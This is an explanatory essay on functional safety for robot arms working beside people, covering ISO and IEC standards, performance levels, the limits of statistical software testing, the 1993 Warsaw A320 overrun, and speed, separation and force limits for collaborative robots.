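# Functional safety and robots whose behaviour depends on what they perceive

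## Functional safety and robots that act on what they perceive

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its protective control functions working correctly. In an example from Omron's *What Is Functional Safety?*, a thermal sensor that cuts power to an electric motor before the windings overheat is functional safety, but insulation that withstands the heat is not, although it protects against the same danger. The sensor, wiring and switch must all act in time, while the insulation protects the motor without having to act.

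Industry relies on functional safety for railway signals, gas burners, crane load indicators, emergency stops on factory machines, and robots. Some robots now use camera images to determine their movements instead of repeating a fixed path.

### An arm beside a worker

Suppose a robot arm lifts metal parts out of a bin and sets them in a tray, while a worker at the same bench packs them. At first the arm repeats a programmed path. A laser scanner near the floor sweeps the area around it and measures the distance to whatever the beam hits. The arm stops if anything comes inside a boundary stored in the scanner, whether it is a leg, a trolley or an empty cardboard box.

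The worker steps in and out all day, and production stops each time. So the factory mounts cameras over the bench and adds a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. The model recognises people in the images and predicts where they will move next. The arm slows down, steers around the worker's hands or carries on, depending on the prediction.

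In both versions, the hazard (a potential source of harm) is a moving arm within a person's reach. Risk combines the severity of the harm with how often it is likely to happen. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes several of the main standards in this field, gives the example of an unprotected process that would kill one person in about ten years (IEC, 2022). A protective function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 lowers the frequency to one death in about 800 years but doesn't change the severity of the harm.

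The basic guide *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004) gives priority to inherently safe design, which for the arm could mean weaker motors, rounded edges and no gap where a hand can get trapped. Safety functions deal with the risk that remains. A safety function is a control function that detects a stated condition and responds to keep the risk acceptable. It normally runs from a sensor through some logic to an actuator, the part that does the switching or moving.

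The specification of a safety function states what the function must do and how reliably it must do it. In another example from IEC, a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, and it must do so reliably enough to cut the risk by a factor of 150. The condition and the response come from an analysis of the hazards, and the required reliability comes from an assessment of the risk. For the arm with the scanner, the first part of the specification might require the arm to come to a standstill within half a second when an object enters the zone.

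The safety function brings the machine to a safe state, which for the arm is standstill. A safe state has traditionally meant no movement or no power, but the two can conflict. A raised arm that loses power will fall unless a brake holds it, so the brake is also part of the protection.

Everything else the arm does can stay outside this specification. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook from the German Social Accident Insurance's research institute, divides a machine's control system into safety-related parts and the rest, which is usually much larger. Choosing which item to pick next and what route to take is ordinary operation, as long as the stop works.

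### How protection fails

Random hardware failures, such as a relay sticking or a transistor in the scanner burning out, come from wear or chance, and engineers can assign them a rate from past experience with the component. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design or software, and it recurs whenever its conditions recur. For example, if the scanner's zone was drawn for a person who walks slowly, anyone who hurries towards the bench will reach the arm before it stops, even when every component works correctly, and replacing the scanner with an identical one will not fix the problem.

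Systematic failures account for a substantial share of incidents. IEC cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. The primary cause was specification in 44% of them, design and implementation in 15%, and installation and commissioning in 6%. The sample is small (each incident accounts for about three percentage points), but specification's lead over the other causes is too large to be explained by sample size.

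Verification checks that the engineers built the system to its specification, for example by pushing a rod into the zone and timing the stop. Validation checks that the specification suits the use, for example that a half-second stop is quick enough for a person who lunges after a falling part. The machinery standard that Hauke and colleagues describe uses the terms somewhat differently. There, verification compares the reliability achieved with the reliability required, and validation then checks the finished safety function against all its functional and performance requirements. A mistake in the requirements can survive both steps, so validation in the first, wider sense is what matters for a robot working beside people.

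### Grades of reliability

ISO 13849-1, the standard most machine builders use for protective controls, rates each safety function by performance level (PL), from a (lowest) to e (highest). The designer determines the level a function needs by considering whether the injury would be reversible, like a bruise, or irreversible, like a lost finger; whether a person enters the danger area rarely and briefly, or often and for long; and whether the person could realistically get out of the way.

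This example assumes that the arm can cause irreversible injury. The worker reaches in more often than once every fifteen minutes, which counts as frequent. The result is PL d if the arm moves slowly enough for the worker to pull back, and PL e otherwise.

Each level corresponds to a range of PFH_D, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if the safety function can no longer do its job. A fault that stops the arm unnecessarily costs money but counts as safe. IEC standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, and the handbook by Hauke and colleagues matches the two scales as follows.

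| Performance level | PFH_D (per hour) | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

SIL 4 is not used in machinery. PL d means one dangerous failure per one million to ten million hours of operation, averaged over many machines, or roughly one every 114 to 1,140 years of continuous running. In a fleet of a thousand such arms running day and night, a failure rate at the weak end of PL d would disable one arm's protection about every six weeks. Anyone near that arm could be hurt before someone noticed the failure.

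The figure covers the whole safety function. For the arm, the designer adds up the values for the scanner, the logic and the drives that have to stop, so an excellent scanner cannot make up for a poor drive. To claim a performance level, the designer must also show adequate measures against systematic failure, which are not calculated as a rate. Hauke and colleagues write that where a design neglects something fundamental, even the best failure probabilities are of no benefit.

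### One channel, two channels

The arrangement of the parts matters as much as their quality. ISO 13849-1 sorts arrangements into five categories, named B, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

The simplest arrangement, in Categories B and 1, is a single channel: one sensor, one logic unit, one switch. If any of them fails dangerously, the protection has gone. Category 1 uses components with a proven record, but there is a limit to what good components can do. If the failure rate is constant, it equals one divided by the mean time to dangerous failure (MTTF_D). The standard lets designers count at most 100 years for this time in a single channel, which gives

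λ_D = 1 / (100 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

PL d begins below 10⁻⁶. An untested single channel just misses it, and the ceiling for Category 1 is accordingly PL c.

Category 2 keeps the single channel and adds test equipment that checks it and has its own means of bringing the machine to a safe state. As a rule, the equipment must either test at least a hundred times as often as the safety function has to act, or test whenever the function is needed and finish before the hazard can reach anyone. Category 2 can reach PL d.

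In Categories 3 and 4 there are normally two channels, either of which can stop the arm alone. A single fault no longer removes the protection. It may, however, sit there unnoticed until a second fault disables the other channel, and so designers also count the diagnostic coverage (DC), the share of the dangerous failure rate that the system's own tests detect:

DC = Σλ_DD / Σλ_D

where λ_DD is the rate of dangerous failures that the tests detect and λ_D the rate of all dangerous failures. Category 3 accepts modest coverage. Category 4 demands high coverage, and the protection must also survive a build-up of faults that the tests have missed.

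These calculations assume that the two channels fail independently. In a common cause failure, one event disables both. Hauke and colleagues give the example of two ordinary programmable controllers, one in each channel, that share a power supply and can both be disabled by a single voltage surge. Heat and dirt can do the same. The standard addresses this problem with a checklist of countermeasures worth 100 points in total, of which a design needs at least 65. This score is a rough measure, because independence is much harder to measure than the lifetime of a relay. Designers also use diversity, meaning channels that work in different ways, because a second copy of the same program contains the same mistakes as the first.

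### The standards

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry, and IEC 62061 adapts it to machinery. ISO 13849-1 has much the same scope for machine controls and includes hydraulic, pneumatic and mechanical parts. IEC 62061 used to cover only electrical systems, but its revision removed that limit, according to the component maker Phoenix Contact. ISO and IEC tried to merge their machinery standards but gave up in 2015, so manufacturers can still choose between them. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. Part 1 deals with the robot itself, which ISO (2025) classes as an incomplete machine, and Part 2 deals with the application and the cell around it. The split makes sense because the same arm poses a different risk with a foam gripper than with a knife. ISO 10218 uses the performance levels described above. The consultancy IBF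 Solutions reports that the 2025 edition usually requires only PL b for a new class of very weak robots, while the great majority must still meet the higher requirements.

### From fences to shared floors

For decades factories kept robots inside fences, away from people, and a switch stopped the robot when somebody opened the gate. Light curtains and laser scanners then replaced some fences, so a person could walk up to the machine without opening anything. Manufacturers later designed collaborative robots to work within reach of people, under limits on speed, distance and contact force. ISO published a separate technical specification for these robots, ISO/TS 15066, in 2016. RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) reports that the new edition of the robot standard incorporates it, so the requirements for shared workspaces are now in the main text.

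Each stage relied more on sensors, but they still had to detect only simple conditions, such as whether a gate was open or a scanner's zone was empty.

### What a learned perception model does

Each high-definition colour image from the cameras over the bench is a grid of about two million points with three colour values each, and the model takes in many such images every second. For each object it finds in an image, the model outputs a rectangle around the object, a label such as "person", and a score between 0 and 1. Some models mark the outline of the body or the position of the joints instead of a rectangle. A further stage uses the positions from the last few moments to predict likely positions for the next second or two.

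Developers train the model on images in which people have marked the right answers, rather than writing down what a person looks like. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its output agrees with the marks as often as possible. The developers then choose a threshold for the score. If it is low, the arm will stop for coats on hooks, and if it is high, the arm will sometimes fail to stop for a worker. The score looks like a probability of being right, but can be read as one only if somebody has checked it against real outcomes under conditions like those at the bench.

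A perception system can produce wrong output for several reasons even when every component is working properly. Fraunhofer IESE's *Pioneering Situation-aware Autonomy and Safety for Off-Highway Machinery in Unpredictable Terrain* lists sensor limits, machine vibration, lighting, weather, dust, dirty or partly hidden objects, the choice of training data and the set-up of the model. The white paper is about vehicles on rough terrain. Weather doesn't affect an indoor factory bench, but glare from metal parts, vibration from the robot's arm and a worker's hand half inside a bin can cause similar problems.

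Fraunhofer IESE also describe the main change when a machine acts on such a model, which is that the surroundings become part of the system. With the scanner, an engineer could predict what the arm would do from the distance reading and the stored boundary. With the cameras, the arm's movement depends on the light, the worker's clothes, what is on the bench and what the training images contained. If the model mistakes a gloved hand for a metal part, the arm may reach for it even though no component has failed and the hardware's PFH_D is unchanged.

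How much this matters for functional safety depends on whether the protection relies on the model. The factory could keep the scanner, able to stop the arm whatever the model outputs. The model would then only choose parts and routes, and the existing safety function would not change. But the factory bought the cameras to avoid the scanner's stops. If the arm is to keep moving while the worker's hands are in the bin, the model has to distinguish hands from parts, which makes it part of the protection.

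Functional safety has only ever required engineers to define a robot's safety functions, not everything the robot does. When those functions depend on how a learned model interprets a scene, can engineers still define them precisely enough to show that they work? Where they cannot, what can they rely on instead?

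## What must be defined in advance, and why

IEC 61508 divides the safety life cycle into 16 phases: five for analysis, eight for design and building, and three for operation. During the analysis, before anyone chooses a scanner or writes code, engineers write down what the protection has to do. They check all later work against that document.

### The safety life cycle at the bench

For the arm with the laser scanner, the team begins with a hazard analysis, which lists what the arm could do to a person in every situation where somebody might be near it. The arm can strike the worker, trap a hand against the rim of the bin or drop a part on a foot. Other hazards arise when the arm isn't picking anything. In *Safe Development*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, Ramamoorthy (2025) recounts the death of a maintenance worker who climbed over a safety fence while a robot was temporarily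 stopped, without switching off its power. The robot restarted and pushed the worker into a grinding machine. A list that contained only "moving arm" would have missed this hazard, which was a stationary arm that could restart.

Each hazard that the team cannot design away leads to a safety requirement. "The arm comes to a standstill within half a second when an object enters the zone" is incomplete. The scanner must detect a leg but may ignore a dropped screw, so the requirement needs a minimum object size. It must also specify the speed and load from which the arm must stop, and what happens when the worker steps out again. For example, the arm could stay still until somebody outside the zone presses a reset button. The position of the boundary depends on how fast people are assumed to walk. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in half a second, so the boundary must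 lie at least that far beyond the arm's reach.

The risk assessment then sets the required level, which for this arm is PL d if the arm moves slowly enough for the worker to pull back. Because this level depends on the low speed, the team adds a second safety function that monitors the speed and stops the arm when it exceeds the limit.

During design, engineers choose the two channels, the brake that holds a raised arm, and the logic between scanner and drives. For verification, they push a test rod into the zone while the arm carries its heaviest part at full permitted speed, and they time the stop. They also disconnect one channel and check that the other still stops the arm. For validation, they watch people use the bench, which can reveal problems that the rod test would miss. Workers might lean over the boundary to reach the tray, where a scanner near the floor can't detect them, or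 the arm might stop so often that somebody tapes over the scanner.

Control of changes covers the years after the robot enters service. If the factory fits a heavier gripper, the arm might need 0.7 seconds to stop. A person walking towards it covers 1.12 metres in that time, so the scanner's boundary is now about 30 centimetres too close, although nobody has touched the scanner or its software. The team has to take the change back to the hazard analysis and repeat every later step it affects. Software updates after release raise the same problem, usually more often.

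### Five premises

A machine that has been through all this is safe only if the following premises hold:

1. Engineers can list the hazards before the machine goes into use.
2. Each hazard has a trigger that a sensor can measure.
3. For each trigger there is a known response that keeps people safe.
4. Engineers can show that the implementation matches the specification.
5. The machine and its surroundings stay as they were when the engineers assessed them.

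The premises about hazards, triggers and responses concern the specification, so careful implementation cannot correct a mistake in them. For example, if nobody listed a hazard, even a perfectly implemented stop function will not address it.

The premise about triggers relies on a substitute measurement. The arm at the bench needs to stop when a person is about to come within its reach, but the scanner detects only whether something has crossed a line at ankle height. Engineers accept this substitute because nearly everyone who walks up to the arm crosses the line, and because most errors are unnecessary stops for trolleys and boxes. A worker can still lean over the line without triggering the scanner, so the team has to add an arm's length to the zone or put up a barrier.

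### How much of the behaviour needs a definition

People sometimes say that functional safety works only for machines whose behaviour engineers can fully define. This claim can mean two things.

The requirement to define a robot's behaviour in advance can be read strongly, to mean that engineers must be able to state everything the robot will do, including every path, pick and pause, or narrowly, to cover only its safety functions. On the narrow reading, engineers must be able to state which condition triggers each safety function, what response follows, and how quickly and reliably it follows.

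IEC 61508 and ISO 13849-1 require only the protective part of the control system to be defined in advance. No performance level exists for ordinary tasks, such as picking the correct item from a bin.

An industrial robot could hardly have reached the market under the strong reading, because it is a general-purpose machine and its manufacturer doesn't know what customers will program it to do. Inside a fence this doesn't matter, because the gate switch stops the arm when the gate opens, whichever program is running. Even if the program were badly written or generated random movements, a person outside the fence would be just as safe. An assessor can therefore approve the cell without reading the program.

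The assessor needs to know the worst that the arm could do. The fence has to stand beyond the arm's furthest reach and withstand a part thrown at full speed, and the engineers have to measure the stopping time under the heaviest load. Some of these limits come from the size of the arm and the strength of its motors. Others need their own safety functions, and Ramamoorthy's examples include restricted ranges for the robot's axes and a monitored standstill. Engineers can leave the robot's ordinary behaviour undefined as long as they know its bounds, whether its controller is learned or hand-written.

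Safety engineers were giving similar advice long before robots used today's learned models. *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* (Harper, 2000) collected it from a mailing-list debate. A designer whose system contained an AI component should first try to replace that component with something else. Failing that, the designer should isolate it or interlock it with conventional components, or withdraw from the project if no reasonable interlock existed. The advice to interlock follows the narrow reading, since it tolerates an unpredictable component behind protection that doesn't depend on it. A camera-guided arm that has to keep moving among a worker's hands could be a case for withdrawal, because such protection may not be possible.

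### What testing can show

Writing so much down in advance is laborious. An alternative is to build the protection, run it for a long time and count the failures, as manufacturers do with relays. This method is harder to apply to mistakes in design and software, and engineers still disagree about whether such mistakes have a failure rate at all.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), put the difficulty clearly. Software doesn't wear out. Its faults are there on the first day, and in that sense a program is simply correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. The inputs, however, arrive from the outside world in an unpredictable order, so the failures occur at irregular times, much as if by chance. If each input has the same small probability p of causing a failure, and the program handles K inputs an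 hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

P(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt).

The product Kp acts as a failure rate, λ, and the probability of running for T hours without any failure is e^(−λT). Suppose engineers want to rule out a rate of λ or worse with confidence C. The test must be so long that a system as bad as that would get through it without failing with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 1 − C gives

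T = −ln(1 − C) / λ.

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁶ per hour, the highest rate PL d allows, the test time T must be 2.996 / 10⁻⁶, or about 3.0 million failure-free hours. One robot running day and night would need 342 years, and 1,000 robots would need 125 days. A target rate ten times lower would require ten times as many hours.

| Rate to rule out at 95% confidence (per hour) | Failure-free hours | One robot | 1,000 robots |
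|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ (weak end of PL d) | 3.0 million | 342 years | 125 days |
| 10⁻⁷ (strong end of PL d) | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁸ (strong end of PL e) | 300 million | 34,200 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (a common target in aviation) | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

An annex to IEC 61508 contains a similar calculation for existing software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces its figures, including 30 million hours for SIL 2 at 95% confidence. SIL 2 corresponds to PL d, so the annex's figure is for the lowest failure rate in that band.

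*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it survives another t hours is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without a failure, there is therefore an even chance of a thousand more. An observer who can test for only a thousand hours, and wants to end up expecting a million, must already expect roughly a million before the test begins.

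Both papers were mainly about aircraft and other systems with extreme reliability targets. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, Butler and Finelli calculated that the first failure would take about 114,000 years to appear with ten copies on test. They reserved "ultrareliability" for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, so PL d falls in the range they called moderate. Testing can work for modest targets. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *Letter to the Editor*, cite the software-based primary protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. Because other protection backed it up, the system only had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, and statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. With demands in place of hours, the formula above gives about 3,000 failure-free demands for 95% confidence.

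So 125 days with 1,000 robots may sound like a bargain. The figure depends on conditions that are hard to meet.

All 1,000 robots must run the same software on the same hardware throughout the test. Daniels and Tudor explain that a change restarts the count of hours unless somebody can justify keeping the earlier ones, and that a test in which engineers found and fixed ten failures is much weaker evidence than an equally long test without failures. Littlewood and Strigini show how slowly finding and fixing faults improves reliability. In one command and control system, the estimated time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time between the 40th failure and the 130th, but this took an almost twelvefold increase in total testing. Engineers find and fix the faults that cause frequent errors first, and those that remain can cause errors very rarely. In some large systems,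 about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

The test must also represent later use. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would run perfectly for 35,040 hours and fail the next day. They take this and similar cases as reasons to distrust the whole statistical approach. Littlewood and Strigini replied that leaving out a relevant date is a textbook sampling mistake, and Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, objected that the examples break the conditions for using the model. These replies are statistically correct, but a tester can sample the dates properly only after realising that the date matters. That is easy to guess for a program with a calendar in it, but it is much harder to guess what matters for the arm's cameras, where it might be the colour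 of a glove.

Finally, every failure during the test has to be detected. If the scanner misses a leg while the arm is at the far end of its path, nobody is hurt and the failure goes unrecorded. The test therefore needs a separate and trustworthy way to determine when the arm should have stopped. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back on their earlier paper, that cheap computing now makes very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the simulator, and whatever judges the answers, can be trusted.

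A physical test rig can save time too. If the worker steps into the zone four times an hour, 3.0 million hours contain about 12 million entries. A rig that pushes a dummy leg into the zone every ten seconds would make that many entries in 3.8 years. This works only if nothing that happens between entries affects the result. That assumption would fail if a counter in the scanner's software overflowed after several weeks of uptime, or if dirt built up on the lens.

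To represent the intended use, the test also needs people working beside the 1,000 robots during those 125 days, but they would be relying on protection that nobody has yet shown to be good enough. A separate, proven safety function backing up the one under test would solve this, but then the factory would already have the protection it needs, at least for the duration of the test.

### What disciplined development can show

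If redundant hardware channels fail independently, engineers can multiply their small failure probabilities and claim a low failure rate without testing the whole system for centuries. Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers can do the same for separately written programs. Suppose three versions vote on every output, each fails once in a million runs, and they run once a second. If they fail independently, the system fails at a rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without that assumption, the probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 10⁻², and engineers could determine it only by running the long test they hoped to avoid.

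The evidence suggests that different versions of a program do not fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers are likely to make mistakes on the same ones.

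That leaves how people develop the software. IEC 61508 prescribes stricter practices for higher integrity levels, covering the specification, code, reviews and tests. These practices are sensible, but nobody has established how low a failure rate they achieve. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of the standard still had no agreement on what dependability they could claim after following the practices for a given level. Daniels and Tudor note that developing software to one of the levels in DO-178C, the aviation software standard, does not imply any failure rate.

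Daniels and Tudor nevertheless trust this route more than they trust statistics. They write that in nearly 30 years no airliner in passenger service was lost because software developed to the aviation standard failed to implement its requirements correctly. Littlewood and Strigini agree that the record is impressive, but say that it is itself a loose statistical argument, and that success after decades of flying is different from confidence before the first flight. Their 1993 paper gives the probability that a method will succeed on the next project as (n + 1) / (n + 2), if it has succeeded on all n earlier projects and one starts with no opinion about it. After ten successes out of ten, the eleventh product still has one chance in twelve of missing its target. This assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no good way to measure that resemblance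 for software.

Both sides accept that testing cannot demonstrate the extreme targets in advance, so their disagreement is about moderate ones such as PL d. There, Littlewood and Strigini have the stronger argument, because good practice and failure-free operation are different kinds of evidence and an engineer can use both.

Mathematical proof is the most rigorous development method, and Daniels and Tudor recommend it wherever it is practicable. Unlike testing, it can show that a program matches its specification for every possible input. But as Harper points out, it cannot show that the specified behaviour is right. A code review or a timed stop with a rod has the same limit, because the reviewer and the tester also need a specification to compare the product with. All these methods depend on a specification, so it is very important to define one in advance. Without it, only the failure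 count remains, with all its conditions.

### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in severe weather and ran off the end of the runway. Its ground spoilers, the panels that rise from the wings after landing, and its thrust reversers deployed late. Daniels and Tudor trace the delay to a requirement that both main landing gear struts register weight before either system deploys. The requirement was sensible because deploying them in flight could bring the aircraft down. But at Warsaw, at least one strut did not register weight for a time while the aircraft was on the runway.

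Harper's longer account rests partly on his memory of press reports. He says air traffic control had given the pilots wrong information about the wind, so they landed too fast and at the wrong bank angle. The wings were still producing considerable lift, and the weight lay unevenly on the wheels. He says the wheel brakes were also late, and by the time everything worked, too little runway was left.

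The software did what its specification required, so the premise that engineers can match an implementation to a specification held up. The problem was the trigger. No sensor measures whether the aircraft has landed, so the system used weight on both struts as a substitute. This works well in an ordinary landing, but in this one it gave the wrong result for long enough to matter. When a system with no fault causes a hazard, engineers now call this a functional insufficiency.

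Harper disputes that the logic was flawed. He argues that braking on unevenly loaded wheels can make an aircraft veer off the side of the runway, which at high speed is as bad as running off the end. His point is fair for the wheel brakes but weaker for the spoilers, which act on both wings and reduce lift. The rule kept the spoilers down until the wheels carried weight, but the lift they would have removed was keeping the weight off the wheels.

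If Harper is right about the brakes, the premise about responses is also doubtful, because braking risked one accident and waiting risked another. He suggests taking off again and making a second attempt at landing, but no braking system can do that. His account also counts against the premise that the surroundings stay as assessed, because the aircraft touched down faster than its certified maximum landing speed.

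Daniels and Tudor describe other accidents like Warsaw. In 2007, an A320 overran the runway at São Paulo, and a software rule about the position of both thrust levers contributed to the accident. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software pushed the nose down after a sensor failed, as its requirements specified. Daniels and Tudor conclude that requirements are the weak link in aviation software, which fits the British study of control-system incidents in which specification was the most common primary cause.

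The Warsaw braking logic was conventional, used no learned model and could be stated in one sentence, but its premises still failed. The scanner at the bench has an easier job, because when it mistakes a cardboard box for a leg, the factory only loses a minute of production. Neither kind of error was harmless for the braking logic, since deploying the spoilers and reversers too early in the air or too late on the ground could cause a crash.

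## Fixed speed, distance and force limits for robots beside people

Standing still is nearly always safe for a robot arm at a bench, so engineers who removed the fences could still rely on stopping the robot and only needed a new trigger for it. They assumed that the person beside the robot would do the worst thing possible, within stated limits, rather than trying to make the robot understand what the person was doing. They then worked out how far away the arm must be, or how gently it must move, for nobody to be injured even in that case.

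### Keeping a distance

Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot so that it stands still before a person can reach it. ISO/TS 15066 gives the smallest permissible distance between the two as a sum of six terms:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is the distance the person walks before the arm stops. Stopping the arm takes the reaction time T_r, in which the sensor and logic respond, plus the stopping time T_s, in which the arm brakes. At a walking speed v_h, S_h = v_h(T_r + T_s). S_r is the distance the arm travels at its speed v_r before braking begins, so S_r = v_r T_r, and S_s is the distance it travels while braking.

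C is the intrusion distance, which allows for any part of the body that can get past the sensor before it is detected, such as a hand reaching over a beam. Z_d is the possible error in the person's measured position, and Z_r is the possible error in the robot's. Fraunhofer's *User Manual SSMPlugin* (2022) describes planning software that calculates the protective separation distance under ISO/TS 15066, but only for industrial robots that stay in one place.

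Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards the person at 1.0 m/s. The arm needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to brake, and the designer allows 0.16 metres for intrusion and both position errors. The table gives the result for two reaction times.

| Term | What it covers | T_r = 0.1 s | T_r = 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | Person walking until the arm stands still | 0.64 m | 1.28 m |
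| S_r | Arm moving before it brakes | 0.10 m | 0.50 m |
| S_s | Arm moving while it brakes | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| C + Z_d + Z_r | Intrusion and position errors | 0.16 m | 0.16 m |
| S | Required distance | 1.05 m | 2.09 m |

The slower reaction doubles the distance, even with the same arm and brakes. Person and arm approach each other at 2.6 m/s, so every extra tenth of a second adds 26 centimetres. A camera system that compares several images before it reports a person may be more accurate than a scanner, but because of the delay, the robot needs more floor space.

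The allowance of 0.16 metres is realistic only for a sensor that detects hands as well as legs. A scanner at ankle height misses an outstretched arm, so the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, the standard on how far to place protective devices from a hazard, adds at least 0.85 metres. With the faster reaction time, that alone brings the required distance to more than 1.7 metres.

The walking speed also comes from ISO 13855. The 2010 edition assumes 1.6 m/s for a person walking and 2.0 m/s for a hand at short range. Designers have to take their values from the new edition, published in 2024, but 1.6 m/s is still in use. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) use it in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* for the conventional method they compare with their own.

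A speed of 1.6 m/s is a brisk walk. Someone who ran at the arm at 4 m/s would need 2.01 metres in the example with the faster reaction, nearly twice the distance the formula provides. The "worst case" is therefore a convention about how people behave near machines. It lets an assessor check a design without knowing anything about the individual worker.

### Turning distance into speed

A fixed zone has to be large enough for the arm's highest speed. If the sensor measures how far away the person is, the controller can use the formula in reverse and calculate how fast the arm may move at that moment. Parma and colleagues give the usual version, which assumes steady braking at a rate a. With d for the measured distance and M for a fixed margin, the highest permitted speed is

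v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(d − M)) − aT_r − v_h.

If a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, and the arm reacts in 0.15 seconds, brakes at 2.5 m/s² and keeps a margin of 0.25 metres, the arm may move at 1.41 m/s when the person is 2 metres away, 1.02 m/s at 1.5 metres and 0.56 m/s at 1 metre. It must stand still at 0.49 metres.

Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025) write in *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* that real installations often rely on fixed zones, or on a sensor that only registers whether somebody is present. Texas Instruments (2025) describes a typical arrangement with a radar sensor, in which the robot slows down when a person enters a yellow zone and makes an emergency stop when they enter a red one. Fixed zones waste more space than a continuously calculated speed limit, but an engineer can test them by walking up to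 the robot and measuring the distance at which it reacts.

Either way, the safety function needs only a distance and perhaps a speed, both of which a sensor can measure, and its response is fixed. The premises about triggers and responses hold here because the designer chose a trigger that a distance sensor can detect.

### Allowing contact

A worker and a robot arm can't stay a metre apart when they reach into the same bin. For such work, ISO/TS 15066 describes power and force limiting, in which the arm may touch a person as long as the contact stays below a limit for the part of the body it hits. The arm measures the force through sensors or motor currents in its joints and stops or yields when the force gets too high.

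ISO/TS 15066 limits the force on hands and fingers to 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms, when a robot arm traps them against something. A brief blow to a hand that is free to move may reach twice that force. The specification also limits pressure, because the same force hurts more on a smaller area. The limit for the back of the hand is 190 newtons per square centimetre, based on tests in which volunteers indicated when pressure began to hurt.

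By the time a joint sensor registers a blow, the blow has already happened, so the designer has to limit the speed in advance. ISO/TS 15066 treats the body part as a spring that absorbs the energy of the collision. If F is the permitted force, k the stiffness of the body part, m_h its mass and m_r the effective mass of the robot, the highest permitted speed of approach is

v = F / √(μk), where μ = 1 / (1/m_h + 1/m_r).

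A robot's effective mass is the load plus half the mass of its moving parts, so an arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load has an effective mass of 12 kilograms. ISO/TS 15066 gives a hand a mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, so the arm can hit it at up to 1.35 m/s without exceeding the permitted force of 280 newtons. The chest has the same force limit and is softer, but its 40-kilogram mass is harder to knock aside, so the arm may move at only 0.58 m/s. Since the arm can't determine which part of the body it is about to hit, the lower speed applies wherever the worker might lean in.

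*3D time-of-flight sensor makes cobots safer*, a trade magazine article on Issuu, explains that designers usually set force limits for a person's arms and hands, and that the robot must not touch the face, skull or forehead at all. The article describes a camera from the sensor maker Sick that measures distances at head height, so the robot arm only has to stop when a head enters its working area. Factories can thus use force limits for the hands and separation for the head. However, the camera reaches only PL c, one level below what the slow arm at the bench requires.

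### The tool counts too

A customer can make an independently certified robot arm dangerous by attaching a tool, even if the manufacturer designed the arm with rounded edges, weak motors and reliable force sensing. If the tool ends in a pin with a tip of one square millimetre, a push of 20 newtons produces a pressure of 2,000 newtons per square centimetre. The force is a seventh of the limit for a trapped hand, but the pressure is more than ten times the limit for the back of the hand, so the pin could pierce the skin even if the arm's force sensing worked perfectly.

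Limiting a robot's force gives little protection from a hot tool such as a welding torch, which burns at the lightest touch. The welding equipment maker Miller accordingly tells buyers of its collaborative robots that the end user must carry out a comprehensive risk assessment during installation. Users must also enter the tool's correct mass and position, and reanalyse the related safety functions whenever they change a safety setting. The *Technical Manual* of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, likewise treats the tool as part of an industrial robot system, along with the robot, control system, power sources and sensors.

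The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 drops the term "collaborative robot", which suggested that a buyer could get safety around people by choosing the right model. It instead uses "collaborative application", meaning the robot together with its tool, the parts it handles, its surroundings and its task.

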